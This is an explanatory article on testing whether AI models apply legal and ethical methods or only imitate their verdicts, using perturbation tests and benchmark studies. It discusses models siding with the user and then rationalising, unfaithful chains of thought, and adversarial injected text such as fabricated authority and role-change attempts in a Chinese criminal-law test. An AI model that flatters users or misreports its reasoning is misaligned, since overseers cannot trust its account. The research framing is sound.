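# Testing Whether AI Models Follow a Normative Method or Only Imitate Its Conclusions

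## What is the difference between following a normative method and imitating its results?

A normative method is a prescribed way of getting from facts and authoritative sources to a conclusion about what is required, permitted or forbidden. Courts have methods for applying statutes and earlier decisions. Muslim and Jewish jurists have methods for deriving rulings from scripture and tradition, and professional codes specify what doctors, lawyers and engineers must consider before acting. In all these practices, someone can reach the right conclusion without following the method, as when a judge decides a case by tossing a coin and happens to find for the right party.

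Large language models now give conclusions of this kind on request. A language model is a program trained on a very large body of text to predict how a text continues, then trained further to answer questions and follow instructions. The text includes statutes, judgments, religious rulings, ethics opinions and model exam answers, so the program has processed many conclusions along with the arguments for them. Its verdict, or final answer to the normative question, can therefore be correct for more than one reason. Method-following is reaching a verdict because of the considerations the method makes relevant, in the way the method prescribes. Mimicry is producing verdicts and reasons that look like the method's output but were not determined by it.

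### How a legal argument works

American law students learn to structure an argument in four parts, abbreviated IRAC: issue, rule, application, conclusion. Touro Law's study guide *Learning to Work With IRAC* tells them to break the rule into its elements (the conditions that must hold), definitions and exceptions, and then match each element with a fact. The guide treats "because" as the most important word in the analysis. A student who recites the facts and then states a result has not yet applied the rule.

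An invented rule will serve as an example throughout:

> A landlord may keep a tenant's deposit to pay for damage only if the landlord sends the tenant a written list of the damage within 30 days of the tenant moving out, unless the tenant left no address.

Suppose the tenant broke a door, the repair costs as much as the deposit, nobody disputes either point, and the law sets no further conditions. The tenant left an address and the landlord sent a written list on day 20. The issue is whether the landlord may keep the deposit. The elements are damage, a list, writing, and the 30-day limit; the missing address is an exception. The landlord may keep the money because the door is broken, because the list was in writing, and because day 20 falls inside the limit. In compact form:

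keep = damage AND ((written list AND day ≤ 30) OR no address)

A perturbation test changes one feature of a case and checks whether the verdict responds as the method requires. If the tenant is a bus driver instead of a nurse, the landlord still keeps the deposit. This change is immaterial, which means that under the method it must not alter the verdict. If the list goes out on day 40, the landlord must return the deposit. This change is material, which means that it must alter the verdict. But if the list goes out on day 40 and the tenant left no address, the exception applies and the landlord may keep the deposit, so the date no longer affects the verdict. Whether a fact is material depends on the other facts, which is why a list of "important words" cannot replace the rule.

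Real statutes are more complicated than the invented rule. The Michigan Legislature's *Landlord and Tenant Relationships* (1972) also gives the landlord 30 days, but it requires the landlord to estimate the repair cost for each damaged item and return the rest of the deposit. Under Michigan Courts' *Specific Landlord-Tenant Laws*, the landlord need not send the notice if the tenant leaves no forwarding address, though the tenant may still claim the deposit later. The tenant need not supply an address if the landlord failed to warn, in bold type of a set size, that one was necessary. A model that had learned Michigan law could get the invented rule wrong by applying the real one.

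Courts use precedents as well as statutes. A precedent is a court's decision on a disputed point of law that later courts must take into account. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Precedent and Analogy in Legal Reasoning* divides a typical judgment into the facts, the legal issue, the reasoning, the ruling on the issue, and the result for the parties. The ruling, which lawyers call the *ratio decidendi*, binds later courts, but other remarks in the judgment do not. In common-law systems such as those of England and the United States, the ruling can bind even a court that thinks it mistaken. Following the method may therefore require a verdict that the reasoner would not have chosen.

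A precedent governs a later case only if the two are the same in the relevant respects, and courts seldom write down exactly which respects those are. The encyclopedia's example is a manufacturer held liable to someone who fell ill after drinking ginger beer from an opaque bottle with a decomposing snail in it. Is that a ruling about drinks, about things people consume, or about any article that can injure if a maker is careless? A later court can also *distinguish* the precedent, declining to follow it because of some further fact. Suppose a court has ruled that an e-mailed list counts as a written one, and in the next case the landlord e-mailed the list to an account that the landlord knew the tenant had closed. The second court may rule for the tenant, on two conditions. Its narrower ruling must keep the facts on which the first ruling rested, and must still support the result of the first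 case. (Researchers who model this kind of reasoning on computers speak of factors, types of fact that favour one side.)

### The vocabulary of testing

A gold label is the answer that a test's designers treat as correct when they score a model. *Beyond Verdicts*, by Snoswell, Kilov and Lazar, surveyed 69 papers on the moral competence of language models and found that 52 of them compared the models' judgments with a reference answer, which might come from experts or from a crowd of paid annotators. Calling a label "gold" doesn't guarantee that it is correct. A gold label is hard to dispute on the deposit rule, but on a contested moral question it may record one reasonable opinion among several.

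The same survey found that 66 of the papers used fixed sets of cases, which may have been in newer models' training data. This is why researchers are interested in a model's training cut-off, the date after which no text entered its training data, and in novel cases, which cannot have appeared in that data with their answers.

A chain of thought is the reasoning a model writes before its answer. Developers first obtained it by asking models to think step by step, and later trained "reasoning models" to do it at length. It resembles a judicial opinion, except that writing it can also help the model reach the answer. As Millière and Rathkopf (2024) explain in *Anthropocentric Bias in Language Model Evaluation*, a model that must answer at once can carry out only a limited amount of sequential computation, and each piece of text it writes gives it another step to build on. But the written steps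 may also play no part in producing the answer. Faithfulness is the degree to which the stated reasoning reports what produced the answer, and measuring it is itself a research problem.

### Four explanations of a correct verdict

A model that gets the day-20 case right may have remembered the answer. If the problem, or one very like it, appeared in a textbook or on a website of exam questions, the model could reproduce the solution without using the rule.

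The model may have reacted to a surface cue, a feature of the wording that often appears with an answer but isn't a reason for it. Perhaps landlords who send careful lists tend to win in published disputes. The words "written list" could then lead the model to favour the landlord whatever the date.

A third possibility is post-hoc rationalisation, in which the model settles on an answer for other reasons and then writes legal reasoning to support it. The user began with "my tenant wrecked the place", the model sided with the user, and it then wrote a paragraph about the 30-day limit, which may contain no legal errors.

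Or the model applied the method, and the date and the address did the work that the rule gives them.

All four give the same verdict on the day-20 case, and quite possibly the same explanation. They can also occur together. Millière and Rathkopf describe experiments on small networks that learned modular addition, the arithmetic of clock faces. Neel Nanda and colleagues found that such a network can already contain a general procedure for the task while memorised answers still interfere with it, until a later phase of training removes them. A large model could likewise hold a workable version of a legal rule alongside many remembered cases, with the rule producing some verdicts and the remembered cases producing others. There may therefore be no single answer to whether a model follows the method, only answers for particular rules and kinds of case.

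### Competence, performance and the facsimile problem

Cognitive science has an older distinction between performance and competence that covers part of this difference and goes back to the linguist Noam Chomsky. Millière and Rathkopf define performance as how closely a system's behaviour matches some standard of success on a task, and competence as the system's computational capacity to meet that standard under ideal conditions. A student who cheats performs well without competence, while an anxious student who knows the material may fail despite having it.

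Researchers worry a great deal about models that resemble the cheat, but Millière and Rathkopf argue that they worry too little about models that resemble the anxious student. They cite an experiment on grammar by Jennifer Hu and Michael Frank. Models often did worse when asked which of two sentences was better English than when the experimenters compared the probabilities the models assigned to the sentences, such as "every child has studied" and "every child have studied". The question added a difficulty unrelated to grammar. A test of the deposit rule can also add an unrelated difficulty. If the test gives calendar dates, a model that understands the rule perfectly may still reach the wrong verdict because it miscounts the days between 3 March and 1 April.

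They also warn against assuming that a competent system must work as people do. A general procedure for adding counts as competence at addition even if it differs from the one people use, but a giant table of memorised sums does not, because it fails on any sum it doesn't contain. This standard can still apply to a normative method, even though such a method prescribes how to reach the conclusion. A legal method prescribes which considerations count and how each affects the result, but not which neurons or circuits must be involved. A computation very unlike human reasoning would still satisfy it if the 30-day limit and the exception affected the result as the method prescribes.

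Researchers from Google DeepMind and several universities, with Julia Haas as lead author, drew a related distinction for moral questions in *Nature* in February 2026. They define moral performance as producing morally appropriate outputs, and moral competence as producing them on the basis of morally relevant considerations. Competence in this sense is more demanding than capacity under ideal conditions, because it depends on why the model produces its outputs. Haas and colleagues argue that tests of output alone run into a facsimile problem. *Moral Competence Before Moral Content* (Libert, Prinzhorn and Henselmans, 2026) summarises this problem by saying that a model may imitate the surface form of moral reasoning while lacking stable commitments.

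The philosopher Joshua May, who co-wrote the *Nature* paper, explained some of its reasoning to UAB Reporter (2026), the news site of the University of Alabama at Birmingham. Models' training data already includes the moral puzzles that psychologists and philosophers wrote for people, along with commentary on them, so a good answer to a famous dilemma is weak evidence. May and his coauthors want new questions whose answers are designed to be hard to guess, such as one involving artificial insemination and a father who becomes his own half-brother. They also want researchers to vary both morally relevant and irrelevant details in a scenario. For example, deceiving a spouse is usually wrong but usually fine if it protects a surprise party, and whether the lie is told on a Monday or a Tuesday makes no difference.

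Ethics has no agreed list of what matters, and Haas and colleagues acknowledge that moral norms vary between cultures and domains. Libert and colleagues therefore drop the reference answer and require only that a model's verdicts stay the same while the morally relevant features stay the same, and respond when those features change. Law usually allows a stricter test, because the rule specifies what matters and in which direction. A model that got the deposit rule backwards, rewarding late lists and punishing prompt ones, could give perfectly stable verdicts without following the rule.

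### Why no set of answers is enough

However many cases a model gets right, some other rule would have produced the same verdicts. This point is familiar from Ludwig Wittgenstein's remarks on following a rule and Saul Kripke's 1982 book about them. If someone writes 2, 4, 6, 8, 10 by following the rule "add 2", the next number is 12, but the numbers so far are equally consistent with rules that continue differently.

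The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Rule-Following and Intentionality* (2022) presents Kripke's example of a person who has never added numbers as large as 57 and now works out 68 + 57, answering 125. A sceptic suggests that by "plus" the person always meant another function, "quus", which agrees with addition for numbers below 57 and otherwise gives 5. Every sum the person has ever done fits both functions. Citing a general instruction learned at school does not help, because the sceptic can reinterpret the words of the instruction too. Citing what the person is disposed to answer does not help either, because those dispositions cover only numbers up to some size, and the sceptic can define a new quus that differs from addition beyond that size.

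The deposit rule has its own quus-like rivals:

| What might be producing the verdicts | Day 20, address left | Day 40, address left | Day 40, no address |
|---|---|---|---|
| The full rule | keep | return | keep |
| "The landlord always wins" | keep | keep | keep |
| The 30-day limit without the exception | keep | return | return |
| The full rule for deposits under $5,000, and "the tenant wins" above that | keep | return | keep |

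If the deposits in these cases are all small, the last row matches the full rule in every case. "The landlord always wins" is a much cruder rule, but it still gets two cases out of three right. It would do better on a test where most landlords met the deadline.

Kripke's puzzle is not quite the same as the tester's. His sceptic allows the person complete knowledge of their own mind and behaviour, and still denies that any fact settles which function they meant. On the usual reading, that is a doubt about whether such facts exist. Someone testing a model can assume that some particular computation produced the verdict and try to find out which. Looking inside the model helps with that more modest task, although Kripke's list of answers that fail against the sceptic includes being a machine whose operations embody addition. It also helps to choose cases on which plausible rival computations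 disagree. The day-40 case without an address is more informative than fifty more cases like the day-20 one. But a good result eliminates only the rivals that somebody thought of.

### How judges decide and how they justify

Legal theorists had a version of this argument about people long before language models existed. The American legal realists of the early twentieth century doubted that judges reach decisions by deducing them from rules. Jerome Frank held that a judge usually starts from a vaguely formed conclusion and then looks for premises to support it. On this view, a written opinion that proceeds from rule to result does not describe how the judge reached the decision.

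Richard Wasserstrom argued in *The Judicial Decision* (1961) that the realists and their formalist opponents were describing different things, discovery and justification. *Discovery and Justification of Judicial Decisions* (Silveira, 2014) defines discovery as how a judge actually reaches a decision, and justification as how the judge publicly defends it. Wasserstrom gives the example of a scientist who writes a thousand chemical formulas on slips of paper, draws one from a hat, and announces that it is a vaccine against cancer. This is an absurd way to find a vaccine, but whether the vaccine works is a separate question that testing will answer.

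If justification is all that matters, a model that rationalises after the fact has done nothing wrong so long as the argument holds up. Some legal philosophy lends support to this view. On Silveira's account, Joseph Raz thinks that conformity with a norm is what counts, so even someone who does the required action by chance has satisfied the norm. Others, including Bruce Anderson, reply that the process of discovery can be studied and that nobody can properly understand a decision without it.

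For a single deposit dispute with a clear rule, Wasserstrom's view seems like the right standard for judging the verdict, because a reader can check the argument against the rule and the dates, and knowing how the model reached the verdict adds little. The standard works less well when nobody checks the argument or when the law would support either verdict. Suppose the landlord texted photographs of the damage with short captions. A competent lawyer could argue either way about whether that counts as a written list, so if a model's verdict depended on which party was asking, an impeccable justification would conceal it. A sound argument in one case is also poor evidence about the next case if the argument had no part in producing the verdict.

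Frank's judge also shows that someone can reach a conclusion early and still follow a method. According to Frank, a judge who cannot find satisfactory premises for the first conclusion will drop it and look for another, unless the judge is "arbitrary or mad". A hunch that has to pass this check depends on the method, whereas in post-hoc rationalisation the person would keep the answer whatever the search for reasons turned up.

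### A working definition

These arguments suggest a standard that researchers can test. A model follows a normative method, over some range of cases, to the extent that its verdicts meet four conditions:

- They respond to what the method makes relevant. Moving the list from day 20 to day 40 changes the verdict if the tenant left an address, and leaves it alone if the tenant did not.
- They ignore the rest. The tenant's job, the user's tone and the order of the sentences have no effect.
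- They extend to new cases, including combinations of facts, and if possible rules, for which the model has no answer to remember.
- They depend on the reasons given. If the model cites the 30-day limit, then a different limit, or a different finding about the date, would have led it to a different verdict where the rule requires one.

A model that relies on surface cues should fail the first two conditions, and one that relies on remembered answers should fail the third. The fourth is meant to detect post-hoc rationalisation. It is the hardest to test, because it depends on what would have happened if the reasons had been different, and it is stricter than what Wasserstrom asks of judges. None of the conditions requires a model to be conscious or to understand the law as a lawyer does. A model can meet each condition to a greater or lesser degree. A failure may come from a miscounted date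 or a confusing question, so testers should check for these before concluding that the model lacks the method.

To use the definition, a tester has to know what the method makes relevant, and some methods are vaguer about this than others. The classic dispute is over a rule that bans vehicles from a park. H.L.A. Hart wrote in 1958, in a passage reproduced on Harvard's *legal theory* page, that the ban plainly covers a car, but that bicycles, roller skates and toy cars fall into a "penumbra" where the word neither clearly applies nor clearly fails to. *A Critical Guide to Vehicles in the Park* (Schauer, 2008) recounts Lon Fuller's objection that the language of a rule can never determine an outcome by itself. If Fuller is right, a rule's purpose may matter even in cases that look easy. For example, a landlord who hands over the list in person on day 2 has not, strictly, "sent" it, but few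 people would want the tenant to win on that ground. Gold labels are safest for cases outside Hart's penumbra and become steadily more disputable the further a case falls into it.

Religious jurisprudence and professional codes also have unsettled areas. Islamic jurists, for instance, draw on the Qur'an, reports of the Prophet's words and practice, scholarly consensus, and analogy from settled cases, but the schools of law differ over how to use them. In the table, "authority" means the statute, precedent, clause or text cited as the basis for a verdict.

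| Method | What it makes relevant | Where it leaves the answer open |
|---|---|---|
| Statutes | The elements, definitions and exceptions in the text, and the facts that match them | Words at the edge of their meaning; gaps between wording and purpose; provisions that conflict |
| Precedents | The facts on which the earlier ruling rested; the rank of the court; differences that would support a narrower ruling | How general the ruling is; whether to follow or distinguish it |
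| Religious jurisprudence | The tradition's recognised authorities and their ranking; the interpretive rules of a school; the reason behind an earlier ruling | Disagreement between schools; whether an old ruling's reason reaches a new situation |
| Professional codes | The duties of the role; the client's or patient's interests and consent; stated exceptions | Duties that pull against each other; terms such as "reasonable" that leave the matter to judgement |

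## Why do scores on legal and ethics benchmarks not settle the question?

A benchmark is a fixed set of questions and a fixed scoring method, so anyone can use it to compare models. In August 2023, Guha, Nyarko and colleagues published *LegalBench*, a large legal benchmark of 162 tasks from 36 sources, and tested 20 models on it. Lawyers wrote many of the tasks specifically for the benchmark.

The tasks fall into six types. Four match the steps of IRAC: issue-spotting, rule-recall, rule-application (explaining how the rule leads to the result) and rule-conclusion (giving only the result). The other two are interpretation (working out what a legal text means) and rhetorical understanding (working out what purpose an argument serves).

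A model can easily reach the right legal conclusion without applying the legal rule. In an example from Guha and colleagues, a company sells mostly in Texas, has a factory in Florida, and has its headquarters in California, where its chief executive and board work. A court needs to know the company's "principal place of business". Under a Supreme Court ruling, that is the place from which senior officers direct the company, so the answer is California. But a model that only looked for the word "headquarters" would also answer California. Its error would show only in a case where the officers worked somewhere other than the headquarters.

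LegalBench no longer separates strong models very well. On 13 October 2026, Claude Fable 5 led Vals AI's *LegalBench* ranking with 88.56%, and more than forty models scored above 84%. GPT-4 Turbo, from 2023, had 80.46%. Newer tests are harder. For Vals AI's *Legal Research Bench*, practising lawyers wrote research questions on US law and listed what a correct answer must contain. An answer counts only if it contains everything on the list. The best model on 5 November 2026, Gemini 4 Carbon, met that standard on 55.77% of the questions. Across all models the rate was 28.4%, and it dropped to 20.7% on questions that involved reconciling several authorities. On Vals AI's *HLAB-Vals-1.1*, where models complete legal work using documents and spreadsheets, the top pass rate on 19 November was 27.08%.

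These scores depend heavily on the scoring rule. In a legal test by Artificial Analysis, OpenAI's Astra for Law 6.2 met 94.4% of the criteria but passed only 20.8% of the tasks outright. The two figures are compatible, because a model that missed each criterion independently 5.6% of the time would meet every criterion in a 27-criterion task about one time in five. We cannot tell from either figure whether the model missed criteria because it made mistakes in applying the law or because it was not applying the law.

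### Remembering the case

Court judgments are public, so the text that many legal tests are built from is probably in the training data too. Arvin (2025) investigated this in *Identifying Legal Holdings with LLMs* using CaseHOLD, a multiple-choice test based on American judgments. Each question shows a passage in which a judge cites an earlier case, but leaves out the judge's short description of the holding (the legal rule that the earlier case established or applied). The model picks the missing description from five options. Arvin ran eight models on all 5,314 questions in the test set. GPT-4o, a 2024 model, did best, with a macro F1 of 0.744 (a measure of accuracy averaged over the five answer letters, where 1 is perfect).

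Arvin then had a smaller model replace the case names, courts and citation numbers with invented ones and leave the legal discussion unchanged. *In re Allstate*, for example, became *In re Nationwide*. GPT-4o's score fell only to 0.728, and 88% of its answers stayed the same. The score should have fallen sharply if GPT-4o had been recognising cases by name.

This is reasonable evidence against one crude kind of memory. It is much weaker evidence against other kinds, because the edits changed only about 10% of a typical passage and a model that had memorised the judgment could still recognise the rest. Arvin accepts that the result is not conclusive. The other 12% of answers did change, so either the model was responding to the new names, which are immaterial, or the rewriting accidentally altered something that mattered. The overall score hardly moved, presumably because the new answers were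 right about as often as the old ones.

Even a model that had never seen the judgments could do well here by matching topics. One of Arvin's passages is about the Coast Guard stopping a vessel, and all eight models chose the only one of the five options that mentions the high seas. Showing that a model didn't memorize the judgments therefore doesn't show that it follows a normative method, which is one reason to run experiments with rare and invented rules.

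### Altered documents and missing questions

Molfetta, Cocchieri and colleagues presented *Sycophants in the Courtroom* at the ACL computational linguistics conference in July 2026. Their benchmark separately measures recall, use of supplied texts, resistance to misleading citations, and dependence on exam format. They tested seven models from 2024 and 2025, mostly small or mid-sized.

The first three measures used 1,127 multiple-choice questions about how one piece of European Union law affects another, for example by repealing, correcting or extending it. A model wrote the questions from pairs of official documents. The tested models answered first from memory, then with the documents, and then with altered versions of them. The alterations changed details such as dates, scope and the relation between provisions, so that the text pointed towards a wrong answer without stating it. The instructions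 allowed models to disregard material that looked misleading. Medical exam questions served as a comparison. The table gives the percentage of correct answers for three of the models. Guessing among four options would give 25%.

| Model | EU law: memory | EU law: real documents | EU law: altered documents | Medicine: memory | Medicine: sound background text | Medicine: altered text |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
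| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 70.5 | 97.5 | 14.0 | 86.9 | 89.7 | 18.8 |
| GPT-OSS 120B | 62.6 | 92.5 | 13.4 | 84.1 | 86.4 | 54.8 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 46.7 | 68.0 | 31.8 | 62.6 | 63.7 | 11.9 |

One model scored 97.5% with the right documents but did worse than chance with altered ones. The false text was actively leading it to wrong answers, so the high score does not show that it had mastered the material. Molfetta and colleagues describe this weakness as most acute in law, but their figures only partly support that. The two GPT-OSS models held up far better in medicine, but Gemini's scores collapsed in both fields, and the four smallest models did worse in medicine than in law.

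Following the altered text may also not always be a failure of method. Suppose a lawyer is given a copy of the deposit statute in which "30 days" has been changed to "10 days", and concludes that the tenant should win because the list went out on day 20. The lawyer has correctly applied the rule in the altered copy. A good lawyer who remembered the real limit would check it, and Gemini answered most of these questions correctly without help. But a multiple-choice question leaves no room for checking, and scoring against the gold label marks the answer wrong whether the model faithfully applied the supplied text or trusted anything that looked official.

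The results on exam format are harder to dismiss. Gemini 2.5 Flash averaged 87.3% on law questions from MMLU, a general collection of exam questions. When the team deleted the questions and showed only the answer options, the model still scored 65.4%. On international law, it scored 90.1% with the questions and 84.3% without them. When the team kept the questions but replaced each right answer with a statement that none of the options was correct, the average fell to 51.8%.

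A model that has not seen the facts cannot be applying a rule to them. It may have noticed that correct options tend to have a certain wording, or it may remember these widely available questions. The result shows that most of the marks on this test were available without any legal reasoning. It doesn't show that the model ignores the law whenever the question is present, because Gemini gained 22 points from seeing the questions.

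### Fluent judgments with the wrong law

A natural remedy is to make the model write out its argument and have experts mark it. Candidates for Poland's National Appeal Chamber, which hears disputes about public contracts, must pass a multiple-choice test and then write a judgment. In *LLM-as-a-Judge is Bad*, Karp, Kubaszewska and colleagues (2025) gave the 2025 exam to GPT-4.1, Claude 4 Sonnet and Bielik 2.6, a much smaller Polish model, after the human candidates had finished. The models could search statutes, commentary and past rulings, while the human candidates had to rely on what they knew.

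On the multiple-choice test, GPT-4.1 got 74% and Bielik 70%. Claude ran out of time after 30 of the 50 questions, with 20 right. All three failed the written judgment, which had a pass mark of 50 out of 100. The official examiners gave GPT-4.1 37, Claude 30 and Bielik 8, and all three got zero for their use of legal provisions. Claude cited articles that do not exist, and GPT-4.1 relied on irrelevant rulings and analysed a problem that was not in the case. Yet both got 7 out of 10 for language and style, and the examiners admitted that the judgments had looked legally sound even to them at first glance.

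In its paper, Claude proposed a largely correct outcome, but it contradicted itself and misread key provisions in its reasoning. A test that scored only the outcome would have given the paper credit.

Karp and colleagues also had another model, GPT-4o, mark the same three judgments using the official criteria and a correct analysis. It gave them 88, 90 and 85. For legal provisions, it gave each judgment 28 points out of 30, where the examiners had given none. Many benchmarks now rely on automated graders, and the facsimile problem can affect the grader as well as the candidate, because a grader may give marks for text that only looks like legal reasoning. One written case is a small sample, and all three candidates are well behind the models of late 2026, so the marks are a poor guide to current ability. Newer graders may be better too, but somebody has to check their scores against those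 of experts before relying on them.

### When the marking scheme is at fault

Benchmarks can also give models lower scores than they deserve, and the best-documented case comes from ethics. *MoReBench* (Chiu, Lee and colleagues, 2025) tried to score how models reason instead of what they decide. Fifty-three experts in moral philosophy wrote scoring criteria for 1,000 dilemmas. The 23,018 criteria describe what a good analysis should include or avoid, and each has a weight from −3 to +3. An automated judge decides which criteria a model's reasoning meets. Reasoning that meets all the desirable criteria and none of the undesirable ones scores 100, and the reverse scores 0.

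The team checked whether the rubrics favoured particular verdicts. Two groups of experts wrote high-quality analyses of the same 30 dilemmas, arguing for opposite conclusions. Their average scores were 0.53 and 0.55 out of a possible 1, so the rubrics seem fair to both sides. But even experts trying to write well scored far below full marks, so a middling score may not be a sign of poor reasoning.

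Zhu and Lazar (2026), in *Are LLMs Bad at Moral Reasoning?*, object that the philosophers and the models were given different tasks. The philosophers wrote rubrics listing whatever an analysis should cover, while the models wrote one analysis each and lost marks for anything they left out. In June 2026 Zhu and Lazar had models write rubrics for 100 of the dilemmas and measured how much of the philosophers' rubrics reappeared in the models' versions.

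| Model | Share of human rubric captured by the model's rubric (%) | Score of the model's open-ended answer |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 89.0 | 70.9 |
| GPT-5.4 | 88.0 | 68.2 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 83.6 | 71.9 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 86.2 | 53.5 |
| Mistral 7B | 85.7 | 54.1 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 83.1 | 58.4 |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 81.2 | 54.4 |

The researchers also found faults in the human-written rubrics. The philosophers were supposed to test one thing per criterion and not tie a criterion to one particular line of argument. Many criteria broke these rules by combining two requirements or adding a qualifier such as "honestly", so an answer could make the right moral point and still fail. GPT-5.4 checked all 11,450 criteria for the 500 public dilemmas against the second rule, and after a review by Gemini 3.1 Pro, the researchers changed 44% of the criteria. The average score of 13 models rose from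 70.9 to 89.3.

This is a good reason not to read the original scores as proof of weak moral reasoning, but it is weaker evidence that the reasoning is strong. In the lower half of the table, Llama 3.1 8B, a small model from 2024, wrote rubrics that captured more than Gemini 2.5 Pro's did. Perhaps small models know what matters morally and lack only the skill to organise it, which is roughly Zhu and Lazar's view. Or perhaps the task is easy. Most dilemmas involve harm, honesty, consent and the interests of bystanders, so a long list of such things will include much of what a philosopher thought of. The judge in this comparison also looked only for the underlying moral point, a looser standard than the original criteria set.

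The rewritten rubrics have a similar problem. A more general criterion is easier to meet, so scores were likely to rise whatever the quality of the reasoning. Under the rewritten rubrics, Gemma 3 4B, another small model, scored 89.0 and GPT-5.4 scored 89.9. Zhu and Lazar also point out that the models' rubrics included many considerations that the philosophers had missed, more than twice as many as the models had missed. But nearly half of these additional considerations concerned practical wisdom or framing, such as suggesting actionable steps. The two sides were about even on consequences and harm.

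A model can also mention a consideration without using it. *Evaluations of AI Moral Reasoning Still Miss Half of the Picture* (Kierans, Dutt and colleagues, 2026) makes this criticism of MoReBench, and it applies even more strongly to a test that only involves writing lists. In the deposit dispute, a model could mention the 30-day limit, the missing address and the tenant's poverty, but base its conclusion entirely on the poverty. Zhu and Lazar acknowledge that their results do not settle whether models reach their judgements for the right sort of reasons.

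The group that criticized MoReBench had the opposite problem with its own benchmark on applying moral principles. In *Can language models reconstruct a moral argument?* (2026), the researchers took arguments from encyclopedia articles on three ethical theories and asked models to supply the conclusion from the premises, or the premises from the conclusion. Twelve models scored between 0.39 and 0.51 on F1, which combines the share of expected claims a model found with the share of its own claims that were correct. When the researchers read one model's chain of thought, they found that it had lost marks for mechanical reasons. It offered several conclusions where the gold label had one, or split a two-part claim into two correct halves, and the automated judge accepted neither half.

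Claude Opus 4.5's score on those questions rose from 0.510 to 0.662 when it was told how many premises to supply. Five newer models each scored between 0.65 and 0.68 with their best format and framing. These scores overstate the effect, because the researchers picked each model's best condition after seeing the results, and the number of premises is itself a hint. When every model got the same fixed instructions, the average rose from 0.51 to 0.58. Format and framing therefore accounted for a good part of the apparent failure, but how much is uncertain because the judge agreed only moderately with a human marker and no human experts took the test.

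Kierans and colleagues also tried removing the encyclopedia passage, leaving the model with only the premises and sometimes the name of the theory. This barely lowered scores and often raised them. In one version, GPT-5.1's score rose from 0.544 to 0.679. The researchers suggest that the models already knew these standard arguments, so some of the ability that the first scores did not show may have been memory.

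## Does the verdict change when the relevant facts change, and only then?

If a tester changes a case so that its correct verdict changes, a model that has memorised the original answer should get the new version wrong. A model that relies on surface cues should also get it wrong if the change leaves those cues in place. Two versions of one case can therefore reveal more than two unrelated cases, provided the tester knows beforehand how the change should affect the verdict.

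### Building the pairs

The tester starts from a case with a clear answer, such as the deposit dispute in which the list went out on day 20 and the landlord keeps the money. Before any model sees the case, the tester lists possible edits, uses the rule to classify each one, and works out the new gold label.

| Edit to the day-20 case | Class | New gold label |
|---|---|---|
| The tenant is a bus driver instead of a nurse | immaterial | keep |
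| The list goes out on day 28 | immaterial | keep |
| The list goes out on day 40 | material | return |
| The landlord describes the damage by telephone and never writes | material | return |
| The tenant left no address | immaterial | keep |
| The list goes out on day 40 and the tenant left no address | immaterial | keep |

The day-28 edit is meant to detect a model that has learned only that dates matter. It changes the date, but not by enough to change the verdict. The last edit is meant to detect a model that applies the deadline but not the exception.

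The model answers each version in a separate conversation, so that its first answer cannot influence its second, and the tester compares the verdicts in pairs. Ideally, each edit changes only one thing. The combined edit in the last row is useful only because the table also includes each half separately. The tester should also run the unaltered case several times, because language models choose their words partly at random and can give different verdicts on identical text.

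Precedents make the classification harder, since a later court can often distinguish an earlier case. Some edits can still help only one side. If a court has held that an e-mailed list counts as a written one, and the tester adds that the tenant replied to the e-mail, the landlord's case gets stronger. A model that then switches its verdict to the tenant has made a mistake, even if the original case was arguable.

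### Two measures, and why they need a third

*Which Changes Matter?* (Chen, Cai et al., 2026) turns this procedure into two scores. The model is f, the original case is x and the edited case is τ(x).

Invariance = the share of immaterial edits for which f(τ(x)) = f(x)

Alignment = the share of material edits for which f(τ(x)) ≠ f(x)

The invariance and alignment scores mean little unless read together. A model that always outputs "keep" scores 100% on invariance and 0% on alignment, while one that switched its verdict at every edit would score the reverse.

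A model can score perfectly on both without following the rule, because alignment as defined here counts any change of verdict. A model that has the deposit rule backwards changes its verdict whenever the deadline makes a difference, but always to the wrong one. To catch this, the tester must measure how often the new verdict matches the new gold label, f(τ(x)) = y_τ. It is better still to count a pair only if the original and new verdicts are both right. The table shows what four hypothetical models would score if half the material edits turned "keep" into "return" and half did the opposite.

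| Model | Invariance | Alignment (any change) | New verdict correct | Both verdicts correct (material pairs) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always says "keep" | 100% | 0% | 50% | 0% |
| Tosses a coin | 50% | 50% | 50% | 25% |
| Applies the rule backwards | 100% | 100% | 0% | 0% |
| Applies the rule | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% |

The difference between changing an answer and changing it correctly grows when there are more than two possible answers. Chen and colleagues asked for the list of Chinese criminal law articles that apply, so a model can change its answer in dozens of ways, only one of which is right. They also report how often the new list exactly matches the updated gold label.

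### What happened on Chinese criminal law

The framework's immaterial edits include changes to the defendant's gender, ethnicity or wealth and to the level of the court, paraphrases, references to statutes that do not apply, and instructions meant to force a verdict. Its material edits change what the defendant did, the sum involved, the harm, whether the act was intentional or negligent, or conditions such as self-defence or surrender to the police. A third group tests neighbouring offences whose facts look alike, such as theft and fraud.

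Chen and colleagues compared GPT-5.2's direct answers with its answers under two kinds of extra prompting and with those of LexGuard, a system they built around the model. In LexGuard, one copy of the model reads the case as a prosecutor and another as a defence lawyer, and each proposes facts and statutes. A solver, a program that checks whether a set of logical conditions can all hold together, then tests the facts against statutes that the team translated into formal conditions. It discards any article whose conditions fail.

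| System | Alignment, material edits | New list exactly right | Invariance, immaterial additions |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 74.3% | 69.1% | 5.7% |
| GPT-5.2 with a legal reasoning scaffold | 75.0% | 70.8% | 4.0% |
| GPT-5.2 with worked examples | 73.6% | 73.6% | 7.4% |
| LexGuard | 83.5% | 77.0% | 26.0% |

For the invariance column, the team used only hostile additions to the text: made-up authority, orders to reach a certain verdict, attempts to give the model a different role, and text that imitated the required output. The very poor scores in this column therefore don't mean that GPT-5.2 changes its verdict whenever the defendant's gender changes. The cases were also real judgments with four or five applicable articles on average, and adding or dropping a single article counts as a change.

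The models were also seldom right to begin with. In one group of 38 cases, LexGuard had the correct answer in four before a fabricated authority was added and in two afterwards. The invariance score therefore mostly measures whether one wrong list changed into another. This gives some evidence of stability under attack, but little evidence of whether the model can tell relevant facts from irrelevant ones.

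The alignment column has a different problem, which is that alignment is defined in two ways. The formula in the main text counts any change, but the appendix describes an average score on the cases where the label should change, so 74.3% may not be the share of verdicts that changed. The exact-match column is safer to use. It shows that GPT-5.2 reached the correct new list about seven times in ten, in short constructed cases averaging 135 Chinese characters.

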